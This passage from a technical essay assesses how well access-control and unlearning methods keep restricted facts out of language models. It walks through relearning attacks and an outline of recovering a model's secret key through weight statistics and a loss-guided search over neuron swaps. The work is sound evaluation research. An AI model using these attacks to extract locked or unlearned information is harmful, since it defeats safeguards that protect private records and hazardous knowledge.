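A leak that affects only a few people may also escape a test because none of them happen to be in it. If a public configuration gives away the facts about a proportion p of people, and the people in the test are independent draws, the chance of finding no leak among 400 is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075.

If a test of 400 invented people finds no leaks, we can say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 0.75%. At that limit, a model trained on the records of a hospital with 100,000 patients could leak facts about 750 of them. Lowering the limit to one person in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 people and finding no leaks.

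Using the 9,600 prompts in the formula instead would be wrong, even though it would lower the limit to 0.03%. The 24 prompts about Alice all use the same four facts, and whatever protects her salary in one order of the statements probably protects it in the others. Repeating the test every 50 steps doesn't add new people either.

The results for different people aren't fully independent, because the same fine-tuning run taught the model about all of them. A problem with that run or its key could have caused many salaries to leak together. The 0.75% limit therefore applies to other people whose biographies the same model might have learned in the same way, not to a new model with a new key.

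To learn how often a random key fails, the tester has to count keys instead of people. Testing one key and finding no leak puts an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, which rules out very little. Ten keys without a leak would lower the limit to 26%. Each key needs its own pretraining run, so training ten small models on El Feghali and colleagues' eight chips would take about five days.

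## Tests with disclosed facts and incomplete keys

Anyone who downloads a TLM can retrain it as well as prompt it. Suppose a former payroll clerk has the weights but no key, and remembers half of the salaries. The clerk could fine-tune the public configuration on those salaries and then prompt it for the rest. A tester simulates this attack by fine-tuning the public configuration on some of the restricted facts and trying to recover the held-out ones.

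Because the salaries are independent, training on other people's salaries can't teach the model that Alice earns $83,472. If the model gives that figure afterwards, the figure was already in the weights. Training on Alice's own salary would not show this, because the model could learn it again. In a controlled experiment reported in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret came back within one to three steps of training on the secret itself.

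A negative result is harder to interpret. If the model doesn't recall Alice's salary, the salary may be absent from the weights, or this kind of training may be unable to elicit it.

### Retraining after unlearning

Deeb and Roger devised this test in 2024 to check whether unlearning methods really remove facts. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and divided each into five splits of 157.

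| Question set | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

Independence is hard to achieve with real facts. For WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger removed every question that seemed to overlap with another, which left 785 of the original 3,260.

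They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five splits, fine-tuned it on four of them (628 questions), and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated the test with a different split held out. They also tried six learning rates and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The test covered three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while training the model to keep predicting other text well. RMU disrupts the model's internal numbers when it processes the unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger summarise the results as

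recovery rate = (held-out accuracy after unlearning and retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of what the methods seemed to have removed was still in the weights. In one series on Years, Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the held-out material.

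In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, disclosing 80% of the facts and holding out 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
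| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With RMU alone, the model recovered 95% of its original score. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. The model recovered 91% of the points it had originally scored above that level.

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values. Adding CIR and MCU keeps unlearning from acting mainly on patterns common to many texts. With both added, retraining recovered little, so the test can distinguish weak methods from stronger ones, at least for facts from pretraining.

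Other work has found similar recovery. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models that scored 0% on unlearned facts were retrained on a tenth of them. In the worst case, accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, while retraining on unrelated material did not.

There are two explanations for why unlearned facts come back. Deeb and Roger think that unlearning often teaches a model to hide facts in general, and that retraining on some of the facts reverses this. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think that unlearning damages general knowledge that many facts depend on. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the same change weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much.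 Retraining repairs the damage, which also brings back the other facts. In 50 runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%.

On either explanation, the held-out facts must still have been in the weights. Each explanation also involves a change that retraining could undo, but a TLM's public configuration has neither change. Its training didn't teach it to hide salaries, and the KL term kept its general knowledge nearly intact. So there is less reason to expect retraining to work on a TLM, even though the salaries are in its weights.

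### Unlearning invented facts

The results for Random Birthdays were different. Retraining still recovered much of the information after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers.

A recovery rate of 35% may mean that almost nothing was recovered. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they picked the best of many settings. If the model that had learned the birthdays answered nearly all the questions correctly, the model that had never learned them would have a recovery rate of a little over 31%.

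Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on facts from pretraining. However, they had only one set of fine-tuned facts, and their results depended on how they built it. An earlier version mistakenly gave a few names more than one birthday, and retraining then did recover the information. The 400 biographies avoid this problem because every person has a different name.

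Later work supports the warning in part. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in two models that process images and text. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the invented ones, then applied the same unlearning method with the same settings to both kinds. Performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. This shows that fine-tuned facts are easier to suppress, but the researchers did not test whether retraining would bring them back.

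Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using the fictitious authors from TOFU. They took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned about all 200 authors, made it unlearn 10 of them, and then retrained it. Retraining on questions about the same 10 authors that didn't ask for their names brought back little. Retraining on questions that asked for other authors' names brought back much more, and it completely restored the unlearned names after one unlearning method, SCRUB. Having the same wording in the retraining and test questions mattered most. Fine-tuned facts can therefore also return, depending on the unlearning method and the retraining text.

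Repetition may also affect how hard a fact is to remove. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that when small models were trained from scratch on fake biographies, the facts that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. Facts from pretraining may be harder to remove partly because web text repeats many of them. The TLM was trained on each person's salary 648 times, so its invented facts are not necessarily easy to remove.

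An isolated fact may be harder for an attacker to extract. Its easy removal is not a direct concern here, because a TLM doesn't unlearn anything. Retraining on cybersecurity questions repairs knowledge that other cybersecurity facts depend on, but no such shared knowledge connects Alice's salary to anyone else's.

### Half of the biographies

El Feghali and colleagues gave their attacker 200 of the 400 biographies and held out the other 200. The attacker fine-tuned the public configuration on the disclosed half without a key, changing all the weights rather than just the tier parameters. They ran the attack on three starting models:

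- an ordinary model that had never seen the biographies;
- a TLM after pretraining but before private fine-tuning;
- the TLM whose keyed configuration recalled all 400 biographies.

All three learned the disclosed biographies at similar rates and recalled them perfectly within a few passes. All three stayed at zero recall on the held-out biographies, even after 100 passes. The disclosed and held-out biographies use the same sentence patterns, which should help the attacker, according to Yoon and colleagues' findings.

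The ordinary model controls for what an attacker can learn from the disclosed biographies alone. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show why this is necessary in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on other questions about the authors rose significantly, though it had never seen the answers. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the data. They describe the questions as being about distinct people, but the full set has ten questions per author. If they did not split the questions by author, some of the improvement could also have come from training and testing on questions about the same author. As with FictionalQA, a tester could mistake such a rise for a leak.

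The TLM without private fine-tuning controls for the effects of pretraining with a key, which might make a model faster or slower at learning biographies in general. Only the third model's weights contain the held-out facts, so if it had done better than this control, the difference would have suggested a leak.

The reported zeros are probably not exact. After training on 200 biographies, a model should answer in the right form, so it should guess about three of the 200 held-out ages correctly by luck. One model at one point in training has only about a 4% chance of getting none right. It is very unlikely that three models would all score exactly zero for 100 passes, so the scores were more likely too small to see on the graph.

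A small leak would be just as hard to see. If the third model had revealed three people's salaries, its score would have risen by less than 0.4 points. Separate scores for salaries would make such a leak obvious. Even if no held-out fact leaked, a test with 200 people could only show, with 95% confidence, that this attack's leak rate is below about 1.5%.

### A lock that the test can open

Researchers normally use the held-out test to check whether facts are still in the weights, but applying the key has already shown that the TLM's facts are. The zero result after retraining shows only that this attack failed to extract them.

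Deeb and Roger anticipated such a case, noting that if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others even though the information remained. The only evidence in the TLM's favour is therefore that it withstood the attack, and the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attack was.

A positive control would show whether the attack can open a lock in this setting. The tester would put a weaker lock on the same biographies, in a model of the same size, and run the same attack. If held-out recall rose, the attack would have worked, and the TLM's zero would be good evidence that its own lock is stronger. If recall stayed at zero, the result might be due to the small model, the form of the biographies or the training settings rather than to the key.

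El Feghali and colleagues did not run a positive control. Two of their three models had no held-out facts to leak, so the experiment does not show that the attack can succeed. They contrast their result with earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that a few demonstrations could recover abilities locked behind a password in the prompt. The comparison is suggestive, but the models and the locked abilities differ.

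Deeb and Roger's study includes what is effectively a positive control. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while keeping others. Since the first half had not changed, the suppressed birthdays must still have been in the weights. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover invented, fine-tuned facts from a model trained to suppress them selectively. But the test used an 8-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to a 180-million-parameter model completing biographies.

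A control for the TLM could take several forms:

- *A password.* The tester could fine-tune an ordinary 180-million-parameter model to complete the biographies only when the prompt contains a password.
- *Unlearning.* The tester could teach an ordinary model the biographies and then suppress them with SCRUB, after which Yoon and colleagues recovered invented names completely.
- *Shorter keys.* The tester could train TLMs with fewer swaps. A key with no swaps is no lock at all, so the public configuration would give every fact without an attack. Between zero and 880 swaps there may be a length at which the public configuration scores zero at first but gives held-out facts after retraining.

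Shorter keys would be the most informative control because they would also show how much margin the full key has. But they would require the most compute, since each key needs its own pretraining run.

An easier check would be to apply the real key to the attacked model after every few passes. The attacker's training changes all the weights, and 100 passes over the disclosed biographies might overwrite the held-out ones. If the keyed configuration could no longer recall them, zero recall later in the public configuration would show only that the attack had erased the facts it was meant to recover. El Feghali and colleagues report neither this check nor a search over learning rates like Deeb and Roger's, which would help to find settings that recover facts without erasing them.

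### Part of the key

El Feghali and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no biographies but knows part of the key. They applied a random fraction of the key's swaps and measured recall. The fractions ran from 5% to 100% in steps of five points, and each result was averaged over 100 random draws. Recall stayed near zero up to 90% of the key and then rose steeply. With 90% of an 880-swap key, the attacker is still missing 88 swaps.

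Missing a tenth of the neuron swaps must be enough to prevent recall, even when both attention-head swaps are included. A random 90% of the key includes both head swaps about 81% of the time, so if recall were good in those cases, the average would be far above zero. Missing a head swap might also make the model fail, since each one moves far more weights than a neuron swap, but that can't explain the result on its own.

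El Feghali and colleagues conclude that the key behaves more like a cryptographic secret than a soft control. However, an all-or-nothing score can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a salary takes five tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right grows steadily as more of the key is applied. When that chance is 50%, the model gets the whole salary right 3% of the time. When it is 90%, the model gets the whole salary right 59% of the time.

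The published results make this simple version unlikely. El Feghali and colleagues also measured accuracy token by token. Under the simple version, that accuracy would have been 50% at the first of those points, but it also stayed near zero up to 90% of the key. However, both scores count only top-ranked tokens, so the correct digit could move from tenth place to second without changing either score.

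The tester could settle this without new training by applying the same partial keys and using the model's probabilities to calculate the loss on the true salaries. The loss is 12.9 for an even guess and close to zero for perfect recall. If it stayed high until the key was nearly complete, the sharp rise in scores would be a property of the lock. If it fell steadily from the first few swaps, the attacker would have been making progress that the scores didn't measure.

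The difference matters because an attacker who can measure progress doesn't have to guess the whole key at once. Weight statistics already reveal part of it. After fine-tuning on the biographies, an attacker who knows how many heads and neurons the key moves can correctly identify about 54% of them, mostly by picking those with the smallest weights. This doesn't reveal which neurons swap with which, but 878 neuron swaps involve 1,756 neurons, which form only about 1.5 million possible pairs. If a single correct swap lowered the loss noticeably, an attacker who had identified all of the neurons could test every pair in under two days at a tenth of a second each.

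The former clerk could use the remembered salaries to measure the loss. An attacker without any private facts could use ordinary English text instead. It is unknown whether one correct swap produces a usable signal in either case. Half-applied keys might disrupt the model so much that the loss rises before it falls, which would make a step-by-step search much harder.

El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches for the key and analysis of the model's activations among the attacks they have not tried. They say that they have no cryptographic proof of security and that the partial-key results "should not be interpreted as a formal guarantee".

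## From invented facts to real sensitive information

El Feghali and colleagues aimed all their attacks at the 400 invented biographies. A developer who concludes that a TLM would also protect a real payroll, or a set of virology papers, relies on five further premises:

1. Real items are as independent as invented ones.
2. Real items enter the model in the same way.
3. Recalling facts stands for having a capability.
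4. Results at 180 million parameters hold at larger scale.
5. An average score measures harm.

El Feghali and colleagues don't claim all this, and they list scale and realism among the limitations of their work. But a reader could easily infer from "the public configuration scored zero" that "our secrets would be safe", and that inference depends on all five.

### Premise 1: Real items are as independent as invented ones

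The invented Alice's salary was drawn at random, so nobody can work it out from her profession. Suppose instead that she is real and works at a public hospital that publishes its pay scale. Doctors in her grade earn $81,390 in their fifth year of service, $83,472 in their sixth and $85,610 in their seventh. The medical register shows when she qualified, and an old staff newsletter welcomes her to the hospital without giving an exact date. Together, these sources show that she is in her fifth or sixth year. This public information reduces the uncertainty about her salary from 18.6 bits to 1 bit, so someone who has never seen the payroll can guess it correctly half the time.

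A language model could make the same guess if its pretraining text included those pages. Its public configuration might then complete "She earns" with $83,472 even if the key worked perfectly, and a tester who expected zero would report a leak. For real items, the tester needs a comparison:

leak = (score of the public configuration) − (score of the same model trained without the restricted records).

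For the invented salaries, the second score is practically zero, so the public score alone is enough.

A high second score also makes small leaks hard to see. Suppose the test covers 400 doctors like Alice, and the lock leaks eight of their salaries. Guessing would have got about four of those eight right anyway, so the leak raises the expected number of correct answers only from 200 to 204. Chance alone typically moves the actual number by about 10. If the salaries were invented, guessing would get almost none right, and the same leak would add eight correct answers. With real salaries, the tester would need about 10,000 doctors before a leak at this rate raised the expected score two standard errors above chance.

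Restricted records can also be used to predict each other. A former clerk who remembers half of a real payroll could fine-tune any model on that half and predict many of the remaining salaries from job titles and years of service. Similarly, in FictionalQA, accuracy rose by 13 points on events the model had never trained on. Technical details can also be inferred from related knowledge. If a company keeps a process temperature secret, someone who knows the chemistry may still be able to narrow it down to a few degrees.

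So the premise is false for most real secrets, but the key doesn't cause the failure. File permissions on the payroll likewise can't stop anyone from reading the pay scale. Independent facts are still the best way to measure what the lock itself does. Based on such a test, a developer can promise only that the public configuration adds nothing to what public sources already reveal, which may be very little protection for Alice.

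#### Facts from Wikipedia

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested this weaker promise on real text. In their models, called NULLs, some feed-forward neurons are always active, and each source of training text also activates its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 always-active neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article activates 100. Two articles share an average of only 1.25 pool neurons per layer.

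During training, the model tends to store details found in only one article in that article's own neurons, where few other articles interfere with them. It stores information repeated across many articles in the shared neurons. To make the model forget an article, the operator stops activating that article's combination of neurons.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-5 turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. A fact counted as recalled if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than it gave the wrong answers on average. They also trained a second model without the target articles, which shows how well a model can answer the questions from the rest of its training data.

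Some facts appeared in only one article, yet the second model got a number of them right without having trained on that article. Ghosal and colleagues call these "inferred" facts and the rest "unique". When they switched off an article's neurons in the first model, recall of the unique facts fell sharply, but the model could still recall the inferred facts and those that also appeared in other articles. A tester who counted every correct answer as a leak would have mistaken recall of the inferred facts for a failure of the access control.

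This test is much more realistic than the biographies, since the facts are real, overlap with one another and come in ordinary prose. The researchers also kept some control over what the model could otherwise know, because it was trained only on Wikipedia and they could search all of it. But they searched for repeated facts by automatically comparing meanings, which can miss a restatement. A fact may also count as inferred only because GPT-5's wrong answers were unconvincing. The test also depends on retraining, which is too expensive for most large models.

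Ghosal and colleagues applied the same standard to an attack. They trained another model on ordinary web text and the seven Harry Potter books, switched off the books' neurons, fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. The model relearned the books at about the same rate as one that had never trained on them. But an ordinary model that had unlearned the books with a standard method recovered within 10 steps. The attack therefore works against a weaker safeguard, which El Feghali and colleagues did not establish in their test on the biographies.

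However, NULLs would not replace a key. The program computes each combination of neurons from the article's title, so anyone who downloads the weights can switch an article back on. To prevent that, the developer would have to erase those neurons before release, which would also remove the article for authorised users.

### Premise 2: Real items enter the model in the same way

In the biography test, the model trained on each salary hundreds of times in half an hour, always in the same wording. Training on a real payroll or set of patient files would be fairly similar, because the operator has the records in a database and can turn them into text and repeat them as often as necessary.

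Language models usually learn dangerous technical knowledge during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. One paper names a reagent, another gives a temperature, and each detail may appear only once or twice in billions of words of text. This difference seems to matter, since Deeb and Roger found that birthdays learned in fine-tuning were much easier to suppress permanently than facts learned in pretraining.

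#### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single theme also changes a model in ways that broader training doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each had learned one narrow thing, such as false facts about baking cakes, a habit of giving reckless financial advice, or a secret word to hint at. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after its fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterward and averaged the differences.

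The samples had nothing to do with cakes, but when the researchers translated the average difference for one of the cake models into words, the first was "culinary". When they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference back in as it answered, the model gave a method for baking a cake instead.

They then gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the clues and five questions to the models, it identified at least the general theme for 91% of them. With 50 questions but no clues, it did so for 39%.

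Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by assigning higher probability to words about cakes whatever the text is about. In support of this, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. Even one ordinary text for every ten on the theme made a clear difference. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general theme. But the mixing also made models learn the false facts less well, most visibly in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of ordinary text almost eliminated the trace. General training for chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace to begin with.

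Private fine-tuning trained the keyed configuration only on the biographies, which are about as narrow as training text can be, so that configuration probably has a strong trace of that training. An attacker can run only the public configuration. The KL term limits changes in the public configuration's predictions but does not directly limit changes in the internal values that produce them, and El Feghali and colleagues did not look for a trace in those values.

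An attacker would also need a copy of the weights from before private fine-tuning. Even then, the trace would more likely reveal the secret's topic, such as people and their pay, than a specific fact, such as Alice's salary of $83,472. Revealing the topic would hardly matter for a hospital's payroll, since everyone knows hospitals have one, but it would matter to a company trying to keep a project's existence secret.

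#### Restricted text in pretraining

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, include the restricted material in pretraining itself. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject. During training, the general weights and the virology module together predict each batch of virology text. The module learns from every such batch, but in their main test the general weights learned from only about half of them. The operator restricts virology by removing its module, so GRAM is one of the designs that withhold weights instead of rearranging them.

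In the main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted subjects: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training drew on the restricted texts three or four times as often as their share of the data, which is still far short of hundreds of repetitions. For comparison, they trained separate models on data with the restricted subjects filtered out.

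They score each model by its "compute ratio", which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on everything, needed to reach the same loss. If the ordinary model matched a model's loss on virology papers 60% of the way through training, that model's compute ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one.

With a subject's module removed, GRAM did about as badly on that subject as filtered models trained without it. With the module in place, it did about as well as filtered models whose training included the subject. To simulate an attack, Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens of the removed subject. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt, a method that makes an already trained model unlearn, did not. They also measured this pattern in an earlier test, in which small models learned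 children's stories on 48 topics.

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning on those topics |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first row also shows that, without invented facts, a tester can't assume a model is ignorant of material it never trained on. A model that had never trained on stories about aliens or deadlines still predicted such stories as well as the ordinary model did after 78% of its training. The real subjects are only slightly harder to learn from general text. In one comparison, a 200-million-parameter model that had never trained on the restricted subject scored 0.61.

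Much of that 0.61 must come from harmless knowledge, such as grammar and the conventions of academic writing, but some may come from virology. Roland and colleagues labelled text by source, not content, so an educational web page about viruses would have counted as general text, and every model would have learned from it. The filtered model therefore shows what remains without the virology papers, and it may still know some virology. A tester can calculate what a model with no knowledge of the biographies would score, but nobody has a model with no knowledge of virology to compare with.

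Developers also have to find scattered material before they can restrict it. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering then treated the unlabelled virology papers as general text, and its compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.85. The ratio for GRAM, which trains all its modules on unlabelled text, was 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled virology papers.

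A TLM has no such mechanism. Its recipe treats all pretraining text as public and trains both configurations on it, so any restricted paper missed by filtering is available without the key. The premise is therefore reasonable for records that an organisation already keeps separate, but doubtful for knowledge that a developer would first have to identify in web text.

### Premise 3: Recalling facts stands for having a capability

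Sensitive information comes in at least three forms, and a test of one says little about the others.

| Form | Example | Evidence that a user has obtained it | Closest TLM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Alice's salary | The exact value | Biographies |
| Procedure | The steps for making a drug | Enough steps, in a workable order | None |
| Skill | Writing in Spanish | Good results on new cases | Spanish, Portuguese, instructions |

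Exact match suits a record, but it would be misleading for a procedure. If the public configuration gave nine steps out of ten, exact match would score it zero, although an experienced reader might be able to supply the tenth. Scoring the percentage of steps recovered could also mislead, because a configuration that gave only the eight steps found in any textbook would score 80% without leaking anything serious.

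El Feghali and colleagues did test skills as well. When they taught the larger TLM Spanish, only the keyed configuration improved, and its loss on English stayed level. The results for Portuguese were much the same.

One of their sample prompts is "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"). The public configuration repeated a garbled version of the prompt. The keyed configuration answered in correct Spanish that the capital is one of the cities of the province of Madrid, but didn't name the city. In this example it had learned the language but didn't supply the fact, so learning a skill doesn't guarantee learning the records that go with it.

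The other skill was following instructions. The keyed configuration's win rate on AlpacaEval rose to over 85%, while the public configuration's dropped to about 15%. These add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that the judge, another language model, compared the two configurations with each other instead of with the usual reference answers. In that case, the drop would mean only that the keyed configuration had overtaken the public one. The public configuration's loss curves stayed essentially flat, which fits this reading.

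These tests are good evidence that a key can separate more than memorised strings. They are weaker evidence about dangerous skills, partly because neither skill tested is hard to obtain without the key. Spanish text and sets of instructions are freely available, and anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the public configuration on them. It would be useful to test whether the public configuration then learns faster than a model that never had private training, as Roland and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues did for their own methods. The evidence is also weaker because El Feghali and colleagues attacked only the biographies, which they chose because exact match measures leakage unambiguously there.

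The other reason is that Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, while virology builds on general biology that a public model ought to keep. Roland and colleagues call such capabilities "entangled" and accept that no method may be able to separate them cleanly if they overlap too much. GRAM's results on real virology papers are encouraging, since general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model, but the only measure was loss. The researchers point out that loss usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks. Still, a model that predicts the next word of a virology paper may be unable to help someone who is stuck in a laboratory. A model could also predict virology papers poorly and still be able to help, if the removed module carried mostly vocabulary and the general weights kept the reasoning.

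### Premise 4: Results at 180 million parameters hold at larger scale

El Feghali and colleagues ran the biography test only on their smaller model, and they accept that it doesn't establish how a frontier model would behave. In a larger model, the two configurations might interfere with each other differently, or someone who studied the weights might find new kinds of leak. The researchers applied a key to a model with 30 billion parameters in 41 milliseconds, making about 35,000 swaps, but they haven't trained a model of that size.

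Scale also makes the other premises harder to satisfy. Larger models generally memorise a text after fewer repetitions, so they retain more of the scattered details that nobody labelled. They are also better at inference. The public configuration of a very capable model might infer Alice's salary from the pay scale and the staff newsletter, whereas that of a small model would output "She earns a living".

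El Feghali and colleagues tried two model sizes, and the key separated Spanish in both. The larger model is clearly better, with a loss on English of 2.79 against 3.13 for the smaller one. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model is close in size to the ones that people worry about.

Roland and colleagues tested a much longer series of models, with seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, and so did the amount that fine-tuning could bring back. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A large model also learns what is particular to virology, which it can't learn from general text alone. If they are right, tests on small models understate how well removal would work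 on large ones.

The two largest sizes in the series had only one training run each, and at 5 billion parameters a change in the training procedure made GRAM's results on the retained subject look better than intended. A more important limitation is that the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, while the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do in absolute terms. In a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues caution that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects. The trend shows that removal keeps working as models grow, but a large model may still be more dangerous than a small one when both have had their virology modules removed.

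The trend also comes from a different mechanism. Removing a GRAM module takes its weights out of the computation, while the public configuration of a TLM still uses every weight that private fine-tuning changed. As models grow, a TLM's two configurations could interfere with each other more, because they share all their weights, even if GRAM modules separate more cleanly. GRAM's results make it more plausible that knowledge can be confined to a small part of a large model, which a TLM also needs, but they can't replace a biography test at 5 billion parameters. GRAM is also at an early stage, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in its production models.

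### Premise 5: An average score measures harm

If the public configuration gave Alice's salary every time and leaked nothing else, the average score would be only 0.06%, but the lock would have failed completely for Alice.

An average also treats all items as equally sensitive. A simple measure of expected harm would be

harm = Σ pᵢ · hᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that item i leaks and hᵢ is the damage if it does. An average score is proportional to this only if every hᵢ is the same. Imagine that a clinic with 400 patients is choosing between two locks. One reveals the hobbies of ten patients and the other reveals one patient's HIV status. If the test has one question per patient, the first lock scores 2.5% and the second 0.25%, yet almost anyone would prefer the first.

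The biography test partly avoids this problem. No prompt can score below zero, so an average of exactly zero means that every item scored zero, and differences in their sensitivity don't matter. This holds only for an exact zero and only for the prompts and people tested, since a clean result for 400 people still allows a leak rate of up to about 0.75%. If even a few answers are correct, the tester has to report which ones.

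Average performance is often the right measure of a skill. How well a model writes Spanish depends on its performance over many sentences, and one good sentence from the public configuration would do no harm. A dangerous procedure is more like a record, because one correct answer may be all a user needs.

Tests on real material rarely produce an exact zero, so it is more important to examine the scores of individual facts as well as the mean. Ghosal and colleagues plotted both. After they switched off an article's neurons, the scores for most of the facts that appeared only in that article fell towards zero, but some stayed high. Comparison with the retrained model showed that a model could infer these facts without the article. In a different experiment, the same pattern might have been a leak, and a low mean would have hidden it.

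GRAM's measure hides even more because it is an average over tokens. Roland and colleagues looked at individual tokens and found that removing a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of subject-specific ones. The average gives those tokens no more weight than "the" or "of". Suppose a protocol is 1,000 tokens long and its only secret is a five-token concentration. If removing the module raises the loss on 100 other technical terms by 3 each, the average rises by 0.3, which looks like successful removal even though the model could still predict the concentration perfectly.
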